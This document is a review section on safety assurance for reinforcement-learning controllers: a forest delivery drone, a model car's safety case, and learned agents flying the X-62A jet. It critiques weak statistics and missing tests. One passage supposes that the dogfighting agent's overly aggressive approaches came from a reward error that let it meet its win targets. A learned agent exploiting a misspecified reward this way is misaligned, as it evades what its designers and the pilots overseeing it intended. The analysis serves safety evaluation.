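The process includes a version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. In ordinary STPA, engineers examine the commands that each controller in a system gives. A learned policy turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, so it has no separate module for avoiding obstacles that engineers could examine. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, therefore divide the mission into phases and look for unsafe control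 actions in each phase. For obstacle avoidance, they list four:

- The drone doesn't avoid an obstacle.
- It makes an avoidance manoeuvre when no obstacle is there.
- It reacts too late.
- It doesn't turn strongly enough.

The drone delivers packages in a simulated forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and fly no faster than 15 metres per second. The team trained it with PPO for 20 million timesteps. To test obstacle avoidance, they started the drone a fixed distance in front of a tree and gave it a target the same distance behind the tree. The intervals below are calculated from their success rates and assume 20 episodes in every condition.

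| Condition | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 11 of 20 | 32% to 77% |
| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 8 of 20 | 19% to 64% |
| Three trees, no wind | 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |

The drop at 9 metres per second is too large to be due to chance, but the two failures with three trees could be. The wind of 18 metres per second exceeds the drone's speed limit. If that limit applies to airspeed, no policy could make progress straight into that wind, so some of those failures may not be due to the policy.

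Senczyszyn and colleagues examined the flight paths and attributed most of the failures to turns of the wrong strength. The drone turned too weakly when there were three trees, and sometimes too weakly and sometimes too strongly in the wind. This finding helped them choose a remedy, which a success rate alone would not have done.

The study concludes that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. The policy failed in one of 20 episodes, so its true failure rate could be as high as 22%. A flight through a forest also passes more than one tree, and a drone that gets past each tree 95% of the time gets past ten of them only about 60% of the time.

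In the paper, the drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree without any wind, although it reached the target every time. The team's analysis lists this as a hazard, so the policy fails a safety requirement even in the easiest condition. On the slides, however, Senczyszyn and colleagues report that the drone kept its distance in this baseline test. They also describe the condition with 55% success as heavy wind, whereas the paper calls it medium wind and gives 40% for heavy wind.

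After the tests, the team added a training stage of 3 million timesteps for each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. According to the slides, the success rate then rose from 55% to 95%. The paper doesn't include the retest, and the slides don't give the number of episodes. If the retest also used 20 episodes, the rise from 11 successes to 19 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01).

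The new training stages used the same wind levels as the test, so the retest shows only whether the repair worked at those levels. The improvement may also have come from more practice of any kind rather than practice in wind, because the four windy stages alone add 12 million timesteps, 60% more than the original training. To check this, the team could train a second policy for an extra 12 million timesteps without wind and run the same test on it.

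### A safety case written after the car was built

Mingfeng Yuan and colleagues trained a policy to drive a Quanser QCar, a model car for laboratory research, across a junction without traffic lights. Up to three other cars cross at the same time. They always go straight, at one of five speeds, and drive either cautiously or aggressively. The policy isn't given each car's driving style.

Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, wrote a safety case for this policy when it was already trained and running. A hazard analysis produced two safety goals, to prevent collisions and to prevent unintended acceleration. Sivakumar then applied three of the six AMLAS stages (safety scoping, safety requirements and deployment) and left out data management, model learning and verification.

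The requirements include avoiding collisions at least 96% of the time and performing "as expected" in every situation within the operating domain. Only the collision requirement is testable, because nobody has specified what "as expected" means.

The evidence comes from the developers' own paper, which describes four scenarios with different mixtures of cautious and aggressive drivers. All the cars crossed safely in each. Sivakumar uses these results to argue that the requirements are valid and that the policy meets them, both before and after integration into the car. If the developers ran each scenario once, four successes can't rule out a failure rate of 50% at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a 96% success rate at that confidence level would take 74 runs without a collision.

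Sivakumar concludes that AMLAS can serve as the foundation of a safety case for a finished component. It did help to organise the argument, but three problems were beyond repair by then:

- The safety requirements couldn't influence the reward function or the training, because both were already fixed.
- The developers' results were available before the requirements existed, so a reader can't exclude the possibility that the results influenced the limits.
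- If the developers hadn't recorded how often dangerous situations occurred in training or how many training runs failed, nobody could recover those figures. Training again would produce new records, but for a different policy.

Starting late doesn't explain why the safety case has no verification trials in new scenarios. Verification (Stage 5) needs only a finished policy and somewhere to run it, so independent testers could still have written such scenarios, for example with opponents that turn.

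### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for flight experiments. Learned agents flew it in practice dogfights for the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, a US military research agency. Official accounts refer only to AI or machine learning, but in Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one of the developers identifies RL as a training method.

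DARPA's ACE programme began in simulation, where the winner of a tournament between AI agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot in August 2020. DARPA had planned to use small-scale aircraft next but skipped that phase (*ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). In December 2022, agents from four developers flew a full-size jet against simulated opponents, from varying starting conditions.

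In 2023, the agents flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, they flew defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones. Finally, the two jets flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

Shield AI says its agents practised in millions of simulated dogfights per day against increasingly capable opponents, then had to pass tests in detailed simulations and on real aircraft hardware. To qualify for flight, an agent was expected to win over 90% of the fights it started in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those it started in a defensive one. The company published these pass marks but not the agents' scores.

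Pilots on board could switch the agent off, and the test rules required them to stop a fight below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The Air Current reports that the jet also has automatic "safety trips", which date from the 1990s and monitor over 200 limits. The Air Force left this system unchanged when it added machine learning. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the jets at their nearest were just over half a second from breaking the 1,000-foot rule, which leaves a pilot very little time to react and makes an automatic system important.

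The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) ran a second programme on the same aircraft. One of its officials said the design of the safety trips also let the team update an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems.

Published accounts of failures are mostly anecdotal. DARPA reported no major issues in the first flights but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving their size. Shield AI reports that pilots found its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested limiting its closing speed according to distance. Engineers added the limit to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately.

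Shield AI presents this as an example of the gap between simulation and flight, but it could equally be a reward error. If the reward counted hits but not the difficulty of a controlled approach, an aggressive approach would have scored well even in a perfect simulator. The published account has too little detail to tell which it was. Either way, the pilots had to notice the behaviour, because the agent could meet its win and loss targets while doing it.

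The Test Pilot School's most prominent safety result is that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging but hard to convert into a failure rate. Kohler counts 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, so the flights didn't all test the same system. Even 21 identical flights without an intervention would rule out only intervention rates above about 13% per flight. The official accounts also don't report how often the automatic trips took over.

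DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reported that the Defense Department had also not said who won the fights against the human pilot. The department said that the team had developed new methods to test whether agents obeyed flight limits and combat training rules, but its programme update gave no compliance rates.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a separate experiment, in September 2024, that tested a safety filter on the same jet. The filter passed all 14 of its test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. Human pilots supplied the commands, so the experiment doesn't show how the filter would handle a learned policy, which may fly in ways a pilot wouldn't think to try.

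### Flights in 2025 and 2026

In Have Remy, one of the newer programmes on the X-62A, Lockheed Martin and students of the Test Pilot School trained agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that, to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which made the crew float in their seats.

The developers of Have Remy made dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with random variations. The best advanced to more realistic simulators. At least five flew on the real jet in autumn 2025, in about six flights against simulated missiles. A flight crew took over whenever an agent exceeded the safety limits, though the article doesn't report how often this happened.

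Lockheed Martin claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" from over 100 test points, in a statement quoted in The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin tests missile evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Participants told Aerospace America that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight, and that the aim wasn't to count the missiles evaded, because some were impossible to avoid. That is reasonable, but the team could also have measured transfer by comparing each agent's flight path with its path in the simulator, and published the differences. Lockheed Martin says it used monitoring algorithms for this purpose, but the statement gives no results from them.

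These flights left out much of what an agent would meet in combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A tests did not include real sensors or uncooperative opponents. Flights in April 2026 did use a real infrared sensor, which tracked a real T-38 jet so that an agent could intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

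In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, which engineers had fitted with a conversion kit. The announcement contains no test results. None of these recent programmes has therefore supplied a failure rate for a fixed policy in stated conditions, which is what an assurance case would need most.

### What each case left untested

The table compares the published tests by limitation. "None" means the accounts include no such test, though a team may have run one privately.

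| Case | Sample inefficiency | Training brittleness | Policy brittleness | Reward misspecification | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed aircraft | None | None | Starting conditions, control errors, pushes | Partial: comparison with a calculated descent | Developers' slides only |
| Delivery drone | None | None | Wind, cluster of trees | Partial: distance to obstacles | Developers' paper; the 95% only on their slides |
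| QCar | None | None | Four mixtures of drivers | None | Developers' results, reused in a thesis |
| X-62A dogfights | None | None | Varied starts, simulated and real opponents | Partial: pilots' comments | Official releases and one developer |
| Have Remy | None | None | Move from simulation to flight | None | Developer and participants |

None of the cases includes a test for goal misgeneralisation either. The drone's target was always directly behind the tree, so a policy that flew past the tree and kept going straight could have looked successful for most of the way. Moving the target to one side would have been an easy way to check for this.

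The lack of tests for training brittleness is the most serious gap, because two of the teams relied on retraining to fix the problems they found. The drone's 95% figure may come from a single training run, and another seed might have produced a much worse policy. The X-62A teams changed their agents between flights, so the same uncertainty arose with each change.

Some of the missing data may already exist for Have Remy. Its developers compared dozens of agents in simulation before choosing which to fly, and the rejected agents' scores would show how much training results varied. Developers would have to separate agents that differed only by seed from those with different designs. For the drone, repeating the full wind training with ten new seeds would take at least 320 million timesteps, all in simulation.
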